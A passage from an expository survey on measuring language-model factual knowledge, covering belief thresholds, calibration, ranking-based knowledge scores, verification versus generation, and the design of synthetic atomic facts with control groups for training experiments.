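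If m were 0.5, the double condition for facts would reject the village, which has a probability of 0.02, despite the 11 bits. It would accept Kuuselaid's country of birth even if the model guessed it, because "Estonia" is rare after random passages. Ruling out such guesses requires a baseline from comparable subjects. Control facts, which are facts of the same kind that the training text never states, provide that baseline.

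Ratios of probabilities also have a ceiling. If the baseline is 0.6, training can raise the probability by at most a factor of 1/0.6 = 1.67, or 0.74 bits. A rise from 0.6 to 0.99 therefore looks small, although the share of wrong answers falls from 40% to 1%. Comparing odds avoids this problem. The odds of a correct answer rise from 1.5 to 99, a factor of 66, or about 6 bits.

### Belief as a high probability

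Philosophers have long discussed how belief relates to degrees of confidence, which they call credences. One proposal, the Lockean thesis, holds that a person should believe a statement exactly when their credence in it is high enough:

believe A if and only if P(A) ≥ t

Richard Foley named the Lockean thesis after John Locke, who wrote that assent should vary with the strength of the evidence. A fixed cut-off for assertion probability applies the thesis to language models.

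Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox, from 1961, shows the problem with believing every claim whose probability is above a threshold. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing. If the threshold is 99%, you should believe that ticket 1 will lose, that ticket 2 will lose, and so on for all 1,000. Together these beliefs entail that no ticket will win, but you also believe that one will. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because the same problem arises in a bigger lottery.

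The same thing can happen with a model that has learned nothing about Varro's birthday. If it spreads its probability evenly over the 365 days of the year, it gives each statement of the form "Varro was not born on 1 January" a probability of 364/365, or 99.7%. With a threshold of 99%, it counts as believing, for each day of the year, that she was not born on that day.

One response is to require certainty for belief, which removes the inconsistency. But a language model gives every token some probability, so it would never count as believing anything. Another response is to accept that someone can reasonably believe each of two statements without believing that both are true. This keeps the threshold but gives up the rule, which most people take for granted, that you may combine your beliefs and draw conclusions from them.

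The difficulty appears with only two beliefs. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 to "Varro was born in the same village as Aldo Renzi" and 0.9 to "Renzi was born in San Marino", and the cut-off is 0.85. Both statements pass. If they are independent, the probability that both are true is

0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

which is below the cut-off. Unless the model has some other reason to think that Varro was born in San Marino, it counts as knowing both premises and not the conclusion, even though it has made no mistake. With seven premises at 0.9, the probability that all are true drops to 0.48.

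Tests of whether models can draw inferences from their training data have to allow for this. A model that passes the questions about two premises but fails the one about the conclusion may have reasoned badly, or it may have reasoned correctly from premises it wasn't sure of. The tester should compare the probability of the conclusion with 0.81, not with the cut-off that the premises passed. Two independent, equally probable premises must each have a probability of about 0.92 to give a conclusion a probability above 0.85 by themselves.

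### Whether the probabilities are credences

The Lockean thesis applies to a model only if the model has credences. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that scientists who write about a model's confidence mostly mean it literally, and that models may well have credences, though the current evidence is inconclusive. They also argue that the usual ways of measuring credences may fail even if models have them.

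Part of the problem is that a model assigns its output probabilities to tokens rather than propositions. Keeling and Street try several rules for converting these probabilities into a credence in a proposition, using the question "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" The simplest takes the probability of "Yes" as the credence. This leaves out "yes", "sure" and "absolutely", so the next rule adds up the probabilities of all the affirmative tokens. But some probability goes to irrelevant tokens such as "triangle", so the totals for yes and no don't sum to 1. A third rule therefore divides the affirmative total by the sum of the affirmative and negative totals, as in the calculation for Paris above.

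The third rule fails because of replies like "probably" and "perhaps". They express an attitude to the proposition, so a tester can't discard them the way they would discard "triangle". But it isn't clear how to combine a probability of 0.70 for "Yes" with 0.12 for "probably", since "probably" already expresses a degree of confidence. Rewording the question as "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" can also change all of these probabilities, and no rule so far gives a reason to prefer one wording over another.

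Counting answers over many samples has a related weakness, because a user can make a model look more consistent by lowering the temperature, without changing its weights. Keeling and Street suggest sampling at a temperature of 1 from the full range of tokens, since this matches the probabilities the model learned in training. Even then, they find no explanation of why the frequency of an answer should reflect the model's credence in it.

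More recent evidence makes the idea of belief look more useful, at least for strong models. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. For each case they used 16 prompts, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They then fitted a statistical model that gave each case a single number, meant to represent the language model's degree of belief, and tested whether this number predicted replies not used in the fitting.

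For the most capable models, the predictions correctly ordered between 80% and 95% of comparable pairs of replies, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. Stronger models' decisions also followed a threshold in the inferred degree of belief more closely. The probabilities that models stated in words measured this degree of belief fairly well, although Keeling and Street had judged such reports unreliable.

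The two papers use different standards for belief, so they disagree less than they seem to. Keeling and Street require a mental state that helps to cause behaviour, as in people. Smolin and Wilder test whether assuming that a model has a belief predicts its behaviour, which leaves open what happens inside the model. Smolin and Wilder's cases also supply the relevant information in the prompt, so they don't show that one number would predict a model's replies about a fact it learned in training. But they do suggest that treating each reply as a noisy measurement and combining several is better than relying on one prompt.

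A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often its answers are correct. For example, 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 80% should be correct. In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) tested 14 chat models on multiple-choice questions and found most of them clearly overconfident. The models that answered more questions correctly were no better calibrated.

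The probabilities were still informative. For GPT-4 Turbo, the most accurate model in the study, a correct answer had a higher probability than a wrong one in about 86% of comparisons. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a model with a probability of 0.9 for every correct answer and 0.8 for every wrong one. It is badly calibrated, but a cut-off of 0.85 would separate its right answers from its wrong ones, while a cut-off of 0.75 would accept every answer. A cut-off that works for one model may therefore be useless for another.

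### Ranking the answers

If the order of the probabilities is more reliable than their size, a test can use the order alone. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge of a fact as the ability to score correct answers above wrong ones. For a question q and a scoring method S,

K = (number of pairs in which S(q, correct answer) > S(q, wrong answer)) / (number of pairs)

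where each pair consists of one correct and one plausible wrong answer. The full definition averages K over every wording of the question. A second measure, K*, equals 1 if the method ranks every pair correctly and 0 otherwise.

The score can be the probability that the model generates the answer, or the probability that it replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. Both are external scores, because they use only the model's output probabilities. An internal score uses the activations, the numbers the model computes on the way to its output. If an internal score ranks the answers better than any external score does, the model has hidden knowledge.

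One of the questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The answer list had two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs, each pairing a correct answer with a wrong one. Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, gave "BMW" a generation probability of 0.761, "Volvo" 0.012 and "Volvo Buses" nearly zero. "Volvo" ranked above three of the wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none, so K was 3/8. When the model judged each answer as true or false, K rose to 5/8. The internal score ranked both correct answers above all the wrong ones, so K was 8/8.

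Gekhman and colleagues tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights on about 1,700 questions. They chose facts that are hard to guess: a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label and a book's author. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers at a temperature of 1, used another language model to grade them, and added the correct answer if it hadn't appeared. The internal score came from a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of the model's activations. They trained it on separate questions to tell right answers from wrong ones.

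The internal score gave a higher average K than each of the three external scores, for every model and every type of fact. On average, K was 40% higher with the internal score than with the best external score, and the gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Yet for 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one though the model never generated it. The figure was 7.2% under a stricter count that also required the answer's generation probability to be below 0.01. A test based on repeated sampling would record these facts as unknown.

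A user could benefit if the models produced these answers. Greedy decoding answered 21.2% of the questions correctly, and picking the sampled answer with the highest internal score raised this to 23.7%. When the researchers added the missing correct answers to the sampled answers, the same method reached 32.0%.

The evidence for hidden knowledge has some gaps. The definition requires the internal score to beat every possible external score, but the study tried only three. The study also used one wording per question, and a different wording might have produced some of the hidden answers. A classifier can predict from the activations whether an answer is correct, but this doesn't show that the model uses that information. The classifier is unlikely to have supplied the answers itself, though, because it was never trained on the tested facts.

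Ranking removes the need for a fixed cut-off, so an answer with a probability of 0.02 can get full marks if every wrong answer has a lower probability. The other two problems remain. In the example of the capital of France, "London" outranks both wordings of Paris, so K for these three answers is 0. Ranking also credits the guess about Kuuselaid, since "Estonia" comes first. Gekhman and colleagues limited such guesses by their choice of questions, but the formula doesn't correct for them.

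### Verifying before generating

In the Volvo example, a model judged answers better than it produced them. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, traced how this gap between generation and verification develops during training. They invented 150 facts, for example that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and wrote ten paraphrases of each. They fine-tuned two sizes of model from each of four open families on the paraphrases alone. As training went on, they asked the models to name the cure, to confirm that it was Hoibalbali, and to reject a wrong cure.

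All the models learned to verify the facts before they could generate them. For a while, a model could tell the right cure from a wrong one much better than chance but almost never name it unprompted. In most cases this gap between verifying and generating closed with more training, but in the smaller Phi-4 model it never did. The training loss fell steadily throughout and did not show when the gap opened or closed.

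This is consistent with answers starting from a very low probability. If training has raised an answer's probability from 0.00001 to 0.02, the model will rarely produce it, but it is already 2,000 times as probable as a rival still at 0.00001. That difference might be enough for the model to answer correctly when a question names both the disease and the cure. Davidson and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that verification requires choosing between a few tokens, while generation requires choosing the right token from the whole vocabulary at every step.

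A model asked to verify proposed answers can be right 90% of the time by always saying yes, if 90% of the answers are correct. Davidson and colleagues therefore define a corrected score, which subtracts what a model would get by always giving the more common reply. The choice of wrong answers also matters, because "The capital of France is Banana" is easier to reject than "The capital of France is London".

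When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the models soon stopped generating the invented facts but could often still verify them. In another experiment, the researchers rewrote all the paraphrases to give a different answer. The models switched to generating the new answer but confirmed both answers when asked. Under a cut-off for verification, the models would count as believing both. For some facts, the two answers may not contradict each other, since a disease can have two cures and the training text included no retraction of the first.

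Large commercial models show a similar pattern. Davidson and colleagues tested models from OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 families on share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither generate nor verify the numbers for events with little coverage. They could verify but not generate the numbers for events with more coverage, and could do both for events with the most coverage. This is weaker evidence than the experiments with invented facts, because nobody outside the companies can count how often each number appeared in the training data.

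### When an answer is worth giving

So far the choice of cut-off has been arbitrary. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the cut-off follows from the cost of a mistake. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes that tests state a confidence target t in their instructions. A correct answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer is correct with probability c, the expected score for answering is

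c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

Answering pays if this is above 0. Multiplying by 1 − t gives

c(1 − t) − (1 − c)t > 0

and the left side simplifies to c − t. So a model gains by answering if c is greater than t and does better to say "I don't know" if c is less.

The formula gives a penalty of 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 points for t = 0.75, and 9 points for t = 0.9. (For t = 0.75 the paper prints 2, which would make answering worthwhile above a confidence of two thirds.) Most tests have no penalty, which corresponds to t = 0, so a model gets its best expected score on them by always guessing.

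Suppose the model that gave Paris a total probability of 0.45 is calibrated. With a target of 0.5, a wrong answer loses 1 point, so answering "Paris" has an expected score of 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10 and the model should decline. With a target of 0.3, a wrong answer loses 0.43 points, so the expected score is about 0.21 and the model should answer. The decision changes because the penalty for a wrong answer is smaller, although the model's knowledge of France is the same.

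The rule works only if c is the real chance of being correct, and an overconfident model will answer too often. Plaut and colleagues got around this by using 20 questions with known answers to choose a cut-off for each model, below which it would decline to answer. This considerably improved the scores when a wrong answer lost 1 or 2 points, even though the probabilities were too high.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes a test of this behaviour. A model passes if, at each confidence target, it answers when its chance of being correct is above the target and otherwise outputs "I don't know". It never has to state a probability. Training a model to do this has proved difficult. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier method that put the target in the prompt and based the reward on it, but the model did not learn to behave differently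 at different targets. The paper's own method also trains the model itself to choose whether to answer at a given target, rather than using a separate program to compare a confidence score with a cut-off.

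## Designing synthetic facts that cannot be inferred

To measure how many literal mentions a model needs to learn a fact, an experimenter has to be sure that the model could not have learned it any other way. This is rarely possible with real facts, because a search of the training text can miss paraphrases, and even a complete count of the mentions leaves out other passages from which the model could have inferred the fact. Many researchers therefore invent facts and add them to the training text themselves.

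The most useful invented facts are atomic, meaning that a reader can't derive or guess them from other facts in the data. An atomic fact has no indirect evidence, so removing its literal mentions in the removal test would return its assertion probability to the baseline. Any rise above the baseline must therefore come from the mentions. The experimenter has to measure the baseline but doesn't have to train a second model on text without the mentions.

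### Requirements

The experimenter first has to invent the people and places, because the pretraining text may already state where even an obscure real composer was born. Davidson and colleagues note that modern training sets are so large that it is nearly impossible to estimate how often a model was trained on a given fact, even when the developers release the data.

Each person's town should then be drawn at random, with every town equally likely and nothing else about the person affecting the draw. If the chances are uneven, a model can score well by naming the most common town. Entropy measures how many bits a reader lacks, on average, before learning the answer. With 200 equally likely towns, it is log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. If half of the people come from one town and the other 199 towns share the rest evenly, the entropy falls to 4.8 bits, and a model that always names the most common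 town is right half the time. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) uses the entropy of the values as its "no knowledge baseline", the loss of a model that has learned how common each value is but nothing about the individual.

A model can also infer a fact from the names in it. For example, it may guess that someone called Tarmo Kuuselaid comes from a town with an Estonian-sounding name. Assigning towns at random makes this guess no more likely to be right than any other. But people and language models tend to choose names that fit together when they make up the pairs, so neutral names are safer.

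The towns should be equally familiar to the model. Suppose the list consists of Paris and 199 invented towns, and a pretrained model gives Paris a probability of 0.3 for everyone and divides the rest evenly. The baseline is then 0.3 for the people the draw assigned to Paris and 0.0035 for everyone else. The average is still 0.005, but no person has that baseline.

The rest of the training text must not entail the fact or make it more probable. If one passage says that Ilse Varro was born in the same house as her brother and another names the town where he was born, her birthplace can be inferred and is no longer atomic.

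Before training, the experimenter should ask the model for the answers. If it does better than chance, an invented name may belong to a real person, or a name may contain a cue to the answer. Recording the assertion probability is better than sampling one answer per question, because a model that gives the right town a probability of 0.3 will usually name a different one.

A test before training can't supply the baseline, because training changes how the model guesses. A model that has never read the name of an invented town, Dremmick, might give it a probability of one in a billion as Varro's birthplace. After learning the list of towns from sentences about other people, the model might give Dremmick 0.5%, which is five million times as high, even though the model has learned nothing about Varro.

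Control facts solve this problem. The experimenter builds them the same way as the tested facts, with people and towns from the same lists, but never states them in the training text. Their average assertion probability after training is the baseline.

### A design with 10,000 people

Suppose an experimenter wants to measure how a model's knowledge grows with the number of mentions. A program makes up 10,000 people and 200 towns and picks a town for each person at random. Each person has a 0.5% chance of coming from any given town, wherever the others come from, so each fact carries 7.6 bits of information. The program also divides the people at random into five groups of 2,000.

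| Mentions of each person's town | Passages about the person that omit the town | Passages in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 999 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 990 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

A passage that omits the town could be "Ilse Varro keeps her bicycle in the hall". The group with no mentions supplies the control facts, and its names have to appear in such passages as often as the other names appear in the text. Otherwise only the other names would be familiar to the model from training, and it might answer questions about the control group differently for reasons unrelated to towns, such as by replying that it has never heard of the person. The control group's average would then be too low, and the mentions would seem to have taught the model more than they did.

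The design needs 10 million passages, of which 2,222,000 state a town. At 20 tokens per passage, the full set comes to 200 million tokens, or about 0.003% of Olmo 3's pretraining text. The program should scatter the passages at random through the training text, because a model partly forgets a fact between encounters. If all the single mentions came early, results for the group with one mention would look worse than they should.

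The experimenter also has to decide whether repeated mentions of a fact use the same words. *Physics of Language Models* (2024), a paper on how many facts a model can store, uses "1000 exposures" to mean two things. In one dataset, the model trains on the same biography of each person 1,000 times. In the other, a program writes a new biography each time, choosing one of 50 sentence templates for each of six attributes and shuffling the sentences. This allows 50⁶ × 6!, or about 11 trillion, biographies of each person, so exact repeats are rare.

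The random draw limits the baseline in advance. Let p₁ to p₂₀₀ be the probabilities that the trained model gives to the 200 towns for a person in the control group. The person's real town had the same chance of being any of them, and no training text depended on it, so the expected assertion probability is

(1/200) × (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₂₀₀) ≤ 1/200

because the probabilities can't add up to more than 1. This holds even if the model strongly prefers some towns. If the control group's average is well above 0.5%, the model must have another source of information about the towns, and the experimenter should look for a leak.

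If the model names one town for each of the 2,000 people in the control group, it should get about 10 right by chance. The number will vary, but it will fall between 4 and 16 about 96% of the time, so 30 correct answers would be very hard to explain by luck.

Suppose the average assertion probability is 0.5% in the control group and 8% in the group with 10 mentions. Ten mentions have then raised the average by a factor of 16, or 4 bits, which is just over half of the 7.6 bits between guessing (0.5%) and certainty (100%).

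### Elimination

The program draws the towns with replacement because otherwise a reader could use the stated facts to infer some of the unstated ones. Suppose 20 people come from 20 different towns. Before reading anything, a reader has a 1 in 20 chance of guessing a person's town. Once the reader has learned ten people's towns, the chance for each of the others is 1 in 10. After 19, the reader can infer the last person's town with certainty, although no passage states it. Facts about capitals have the same problem, since a city is normally the capital of only one country.

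A weaker form of the leak appears if the program gives each of the 200 towns exactly 50 of the 10,000 people. A reader could then count the people from each town among the 8,000 whose towns the text states, and subtract from 50 to find how many are in the control group. The average is 10 per town, but the town with the most will have about 18. Naming that town for everyone in the control group would be right 0.9% of the time, almost twice the chance rate. A language model probably couldn't keep such a count, but drawing towns with replacement removes the leak, so the design doesn't have to rely on that.

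### The city that follows from the employer

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) built a set of synthetic biographies that later studies have adapted. Their program makes up 100,000 people, each with a unique full name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. One person, Anya Briar Forger, was born in Princeton on 2 October 1996, studied communications at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and worked for Meta Platforms in Menlo Park. For each attribute, the program fills in one of about 50 sentence templates, so a basic biography has six sentences.

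The program draws most attributes independently, with each value equally likely. Birth dates come from 200 years, 12 months and 28 days, which gives 67,200 possibilities, or about 16 bits. Stopping at 28 keeps the day independent of the month, because a birthday on the 31st would rule out February and four other months.

The city of work is an exception, because the program sets it to the location of the employer's headquarters. A model that has learned where Meta's employees work and that Forger works for Meta can infer that she works in Menlo Park, so her city of work is not an atomic fact. If an experimenter deleted every sentence that gives her city of work, the model might still name the city correctly.

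The employer isn't fully atomic either. If only one company on the list has its headquarters in Menlo Park, a sentence about Forger's city of work reveals her employer. Many of the companies are in New York, so knowing that someone works there only narrows the choice. It also means that always answering "New York" does much better than chance on questions about the city of work.

The dependency did little harm to Allen-Zhu and Li's study, because they examined how a model stores and retrieves facts and reported each attribute separately. But an average over all six attributes mixes facts that a model can only have learned from mentions with one that it could have inferred. *How do language models learn facts?* adapts the same dataset but doesn't tie the city of work to the employer, so it can treat every fact as atomic. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025)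 leaves out the city of work. Each person in its dataset has a birth date, a birth city from a list of 200, one of 300 universities, one of 100 majors and one of 263 employers.

The wording of the templates matters too. For the birth city, *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* uses five templates, including "was born in", "was brought up in" and "spent her early years in". Only the first literally states a birthplace, since people often grow up somewhere else. In the dataset, everyone grows up in their birth city, so a model can learn to treat the sentences as equivalent. But a count of "mentions" still includes some indirect evidence, and a model trained on few biographies may not yet have learned the connection.

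Allen-Zhu and Li also had Llama, an open language model, rewrite the biographies in a more natural style. In its version of Forger's biography, she is a "social media strategist" who moved to Menlo Park to join "Facebook's team". The program had supplied neither detail. Llama added both from what it had learned about Meta, and each would help a reader guess the employer if the sentence naming it were missing. Rewriting can make an atomic fact inferable, so an experimenter who wants natural text has to check what the model added.

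### Generating and screening names

The simplest way to make up a person is to combine real names. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* takes 400 first names, 400 middle names and 1,000 last names, which gives 160 million combinations. The names are common, so some combinations will belong to real people. This matters little for a model trained only on the invented biographies, but a model pretrained on the web may already associate the name with a real person's birthplace, which would interfere with learning the invented one.

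Researchers who study what models believe need names that are absent from a model's training data. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, used statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, with invented names produced by a Markov-chain generator. The generator builds a name piece by piece, choosing each piece according to how often it follows the previous one in a set of examples, so the results resemble the examples without copying them. Two of the statements are that the city of Norminsk is in Jamoates and that a drug called Alumil treats "reticers".

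The researchers then screened out names that were already in use by checking databases, tagging the names with a model, and searching the web. This is a stronger check than querying the tested model alone, because a name can appear in a model's training data even if the model can't produce any information about it.

A generator that imitates real names also copies their hints about location. Norminsk ends like Minsk and many towns in Russia, so a model would probably be more likely to place it in Russia than in Peru. This didn't help the models in Dies and colleagues' study because the countries were also invented. But researchers who placed invented towns in real countries would have to measure such biases before training.

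The study also gives a reason to make the names in every group equally familiar. It included a second set of statements about well-known fictional places and things, such as Bikini Bottom, SpongeBob's home. The researchers put 100 statements of one kind into the prompt and asked 21 open models whether real facts were true. Statements with unfamiliar names generally changed the models' answers more. In many cases the models stopped affirming more than half of the true statements they had affirmed before. The statements were in the prompt rather than the training data, so the effect may not carry over to training. Still, it suggests that unfamiliar names can change a model's answers to unrelated questions, so a control group with less familiar names could differ from the tested group for that reason alone.

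A tester can look at a model's activations, instead of asking it questions, to see how it treats an invented statement. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) used the same three subjects and trained a classifier on the activations to sort statements into true, false and neither. An invented fact should fall under "neither" before the model is trained on it. The classifier picks the most probable of the three labels, so a statement can count as believed when "true" has a probability only slightly above a third. The method is therefore sensitive to facts that a model already half accepts, but a "true" label is weak evidence that the model has learned a fact.

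### Facts written by a language model

Templates produce text that looks nothing like text on the web. To get more realistic documents, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FICTIONALQA*, had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write a whole dataset. It first wrote 100 short descriptions of invented events. To vary these, the researchers gave it a year and some random words for each event and told it to avoid science fiction, including time travel and space travel. GPT-4o then expanded each description into a fact sheet listing people, places, dates and reasons.

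It wrote 15 documents from each fact sheet: five news articles, three social media feeds, three corporate manuals, two encyclopedia entries and two blog posts. It also wrote five questions about each of the 1,500 documents, for a total of 7,500. Nobody should be able to work out the answers from knowledge of the real world.

To screen the questions, the researchers had GPT-4o answer each one twice, once without the document and once with it in the prompt. They kept only questions that it couldn't answer without the document and removed exact duplicates, which left 3,036 questions, fewer than half. This screening removes facts that a strong model can guess, but a wrong answer doesn't show that the right one had a low probability.

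The researchers then trained models from the Llama and Gemma families on a mix of 5% these documents and 95% ordinary web text. The models never trained on the questions. In one experiment, the training text omitted a third of the events, so the questions about those events tested control facts. Each question had four answer choices. The table shows the results for a Llama model with 8 billion weights.

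| Questions about | Correct before training | Correct after training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events in the training text | 31.9% | 45.3% | 13.4 points |
| Omitted events | 30.5% | 43.4% | 12.9 points |

The model improved by 13.4 points on questions about events in the documents, and by only half a point less on questions about events omitted from them. With about 3,000 questions, that difference is too small to distinguish from chance. Without the omitted events, a reader would have credited the whole gain to the documents' facts. Training on web text alone produced no such gain, so the fictional documents caused it, but Kirchenbauer and colleagues conclude that the model learned mainly general patterns in these documents rather than individual facts.

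The wrong answers are part of the explanation. A smaller model had picked them from the answers to other questions, and many were easy to rule out. For a question about who discovered the "Waterfall Whisper" phenomenon, the choices were "tie", "Western and Eastern", "acoustic engineering and psychological principles", and "Thomas Bright", the only person among them. The model chose "tie" before training and "Thomas Bright" afterwards, although the training text omitted the event. "Western and Eastern" appeared among the choices for almost a third of all questions and was often the model's first choice before training. But learning to reject this answer doesn't explain all of the improvement. When the researchers excluded the cases in which the model had done so, it had still learned to answer 21% of the initially failed questions about events in the training text, and 19% of those about omitted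 events.

GPT-4o may explain some of the rest, because it reuses names and plots more than a random draw would. In one question about an entrepreneur with a fleet of ice cream carts, the choices included Lila Sorvino, Dr. Lila Harrington and Lillian Abbott. A model trained on many documents by GPT-4o could learn what kind of answer GPT-4o tends to produce. The researchers looked for overlap in words and names between the training documents and the omitted ones, and found no more of it for the questions that the model had learned to answer. They suspect that the documents overlap more than they intended, but simple word counts do not show how.

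They also describe difficulties that would affect any dataset of this kind. GPT-4o produced many duplicate questions despite measures to vary the events. Some questions had two defensible answers, such as "shared suffering" and "shared suffering and humanity", which may help explain why even the largest models levelled off at about 50%. At higher shares of fictional text (50% and 100%), the models appeared only to memorize the documents word for word. Nobody knows whether the models would learn anything measurable if the share were 0.0005% or less, as it would be in a pretraining run on trillions of tokens.

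Training on the fact sheets, which state the facts most plainly, helped least with the questions. Models may learn facts better from varied text, or the fact sheets may have helped less because there were only 66 of them and the models trained on each one many more times than on each document. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

The dataset is therefore good for studying how models learn from realistic text, but its facts are not atomic in practice. A program could combine the two approaches by drawing the names and places at random and having the language model write only the prose. Open-ended questions would also avoid the problem of weak wrong answers.

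### The mirror design

The designs so far remove indirect evidence and vary the number of literal mentions. The opposite design removes every literal mention and leaves only indirect evidence, so any rise above the baseline must come from inference or from weaker associations in the text.

Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, invented 20 countries and their capitals, and made each capital famous for an animal. For example, the capital of Andoria is Copperton, and Copperton is famous for its lions. They wrote two sets of training text about these facts. One states each fact in ten wordings. The other only implies the facts, by giving each city a temporary feature such as a colour. In an example from the paper, London is red, Paris is green, Rome is blue, and the capital of France is green. A reader can work out from this that the capital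 of France is Paris. The colours apply only within one passage, so a model can't learn them as lasting facts about the cities.

The passage includes London and Rome to keep a model from associating Paris with France merely because the two words appear together. All three cities appear with France equally often in that passage.

A model can still use the shortcut when there are many passages. Suppose an experimenter writes ten passages about France and picks two new wrong cities for each one from the other 19. Paris appears in all ten passages, but each wrong city appears in only about one, so a model could find the answer by counting. Using the same two wrong cities every time prevents this, but a model can then learn, without doing the inference, that the answer is one of three cities, so the baseline is about 1 in 3.

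The control facts in a mirror design need passages that use the same words but support no conclusion. For a control country, all three cities could be green. If a model prefers the correct capital of a tested country but shows no preference among the three cities of a control country, it must have used the colours.

The worked design could include a sixth group of 2,000 people whose towns appear only in passages of this kind. Comparing this group with the other five would show how many literal mentions have the same effect as a given amount of indirect evidence. Zhang, Li and Wu compared their two sets of text directly, and the models trained on the indirect set were much better at reasoning with the facts.

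### Whether the results transfer

Facts that nobody can guess are unlike most of what a model learns. A real composer's birthplace is related to her name, her first language, the school she went to and the orchestra that first played her work. A critic could therefore accept that an experiment with randomly assigned birthplaces measured the effect of mentions correctly and still doubt that we can learn much from it about real facts.

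The objection is strongest against the numbers. A model that already gives "Estonia" a probability of 0.6 as Tarmo Kuuselaid's country of birth has 0.74 bits left to learn, while a town picked at random from 200 takes 7.6 bits. One mention might be enough to learn the country, while a hundred might be too few to learn the town. Random towns could therefore overestimate how many mentions a real fact needs. They could also underestimate it, because real mentions compete with contradictory ones and with facts about other people of the same name. An experiment with random towns can't show which effect is larger.

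The objection has less force against findings about how models learn. *How do language models learn facts?* defends the synthetic biographies on the grounds that small models trained on them store and use knowledge much as large language models do. Davidson and colleagues found that models learned to verify invented facts before they could generate them, and the same order appeared in commercial models' answers about real events. This agreement supports the order of the stages but doesn't show how many mentions of a fact each stage takes.

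Some real facts are also close to atomic. A person's birthday or telephone number cannot be inferred from other facts about them, and winning lottery numbers are drawn at random. Synthetic facts are a reasonable model of these, except that they differ in how often and in what contexts they appear.

An experimenter can also test the objection by making some facts partly guessable. In the worked design, the program could give each person one of 20 employers and draw the town from ten that belong to that employer. Once the model has learned the person's employer and the employer's ten towns, its chance of guessing the person's town rises from 0.5% to 10%, leaving only 3.3 of the 7.6 bits to learn. If the number of mentions needed to learn the town falls roughly in proportion to the number of bits, results from atomic facts could be converted into estimates for real ones. Otherwise, the experimenter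 would have to measure each kind of fact separately.

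## Learning a fact from repeated statements

Kokotajlo asked how many mentions a model needs before it knows a fact. The answer depends on how much one mention raises the probability of the right words and how quickly that rise fades before the next mention. Chang and colleagues measured both in an experiment published in 2024. Later studies support their basic account but show that learning a fact depends on more than the number and spacing of mentions.

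### What one mention does

GPT-4 wrote 120 passages for the experiment, each about an invented entity, such as a government of Mars under a prime minister called Zorgon. Each passage had 15 probes, for a total of 1,800. A probe is a sentence missing its last few words, and its score is the log probability the model assigns to those words.

Five of the 15 probes copy a sentence from the passage, and five more paraphrase those sentences. The other five require the model to combine several sentences. For example, in one probe the model must name the agreement that came out of diplomacy with Jupiter's moons. To do so, it has to connect the statement that Mars opened embassies on two of those moons with a statement elsewhere in the passage that "this diplomatic effort" led to the Mars–Ganymede Pact.

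The researchers then resumed pretraining OLMo. Each training step adjusts the weights once, using a batch of 2,048 sequences, or about 4.2 million tokens. Forty of the passages appeared ten times, word for word, 100 steps apart. Another forty appeared ten times at the same spacing, but in a new paraphrase each time. The last forty appeared only once. After that, the model trained on ordinary text for another 1,500 steps.

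The log probability rises over several steps after a mention, because the training procedure carries part of each adjustment over into the next ones. It peaks within about 50 steps and then falls. Chang and colleagues define two measures, which they call effectivity and retainability:

gain = (log probability at the peak) − (log probability just before the mention)

retention after t steps = (log probability t steps after the last peak − log probability before the first mention) / (log probability at the last peak − log probability before the first mention)

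Suppose the log probability of an answer is −8 before the first mention, peaks at −5 after the tenth, and later falls to −7. The ten mentions raised it by 3, and 1 of that gain remains, so retention is one third.

The gain was largest for exact sentences, smaller for paraphrases and smallest for the probes that combine sentences. When the passage was reworded each time, the difference between exact sentences and paraphrases almost disappeared. The first mention produced the largest gain, and the later ones produced roughly equal gains.

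A 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each mention than a 1-billion-parameter model. But a model already trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more than one trained on 170 billion, so longer training didn't make the model learn new facts faster. Chang and colleagues suggest that models trained on more text know more facts simply because their training text contains more facts and repeats them more often.

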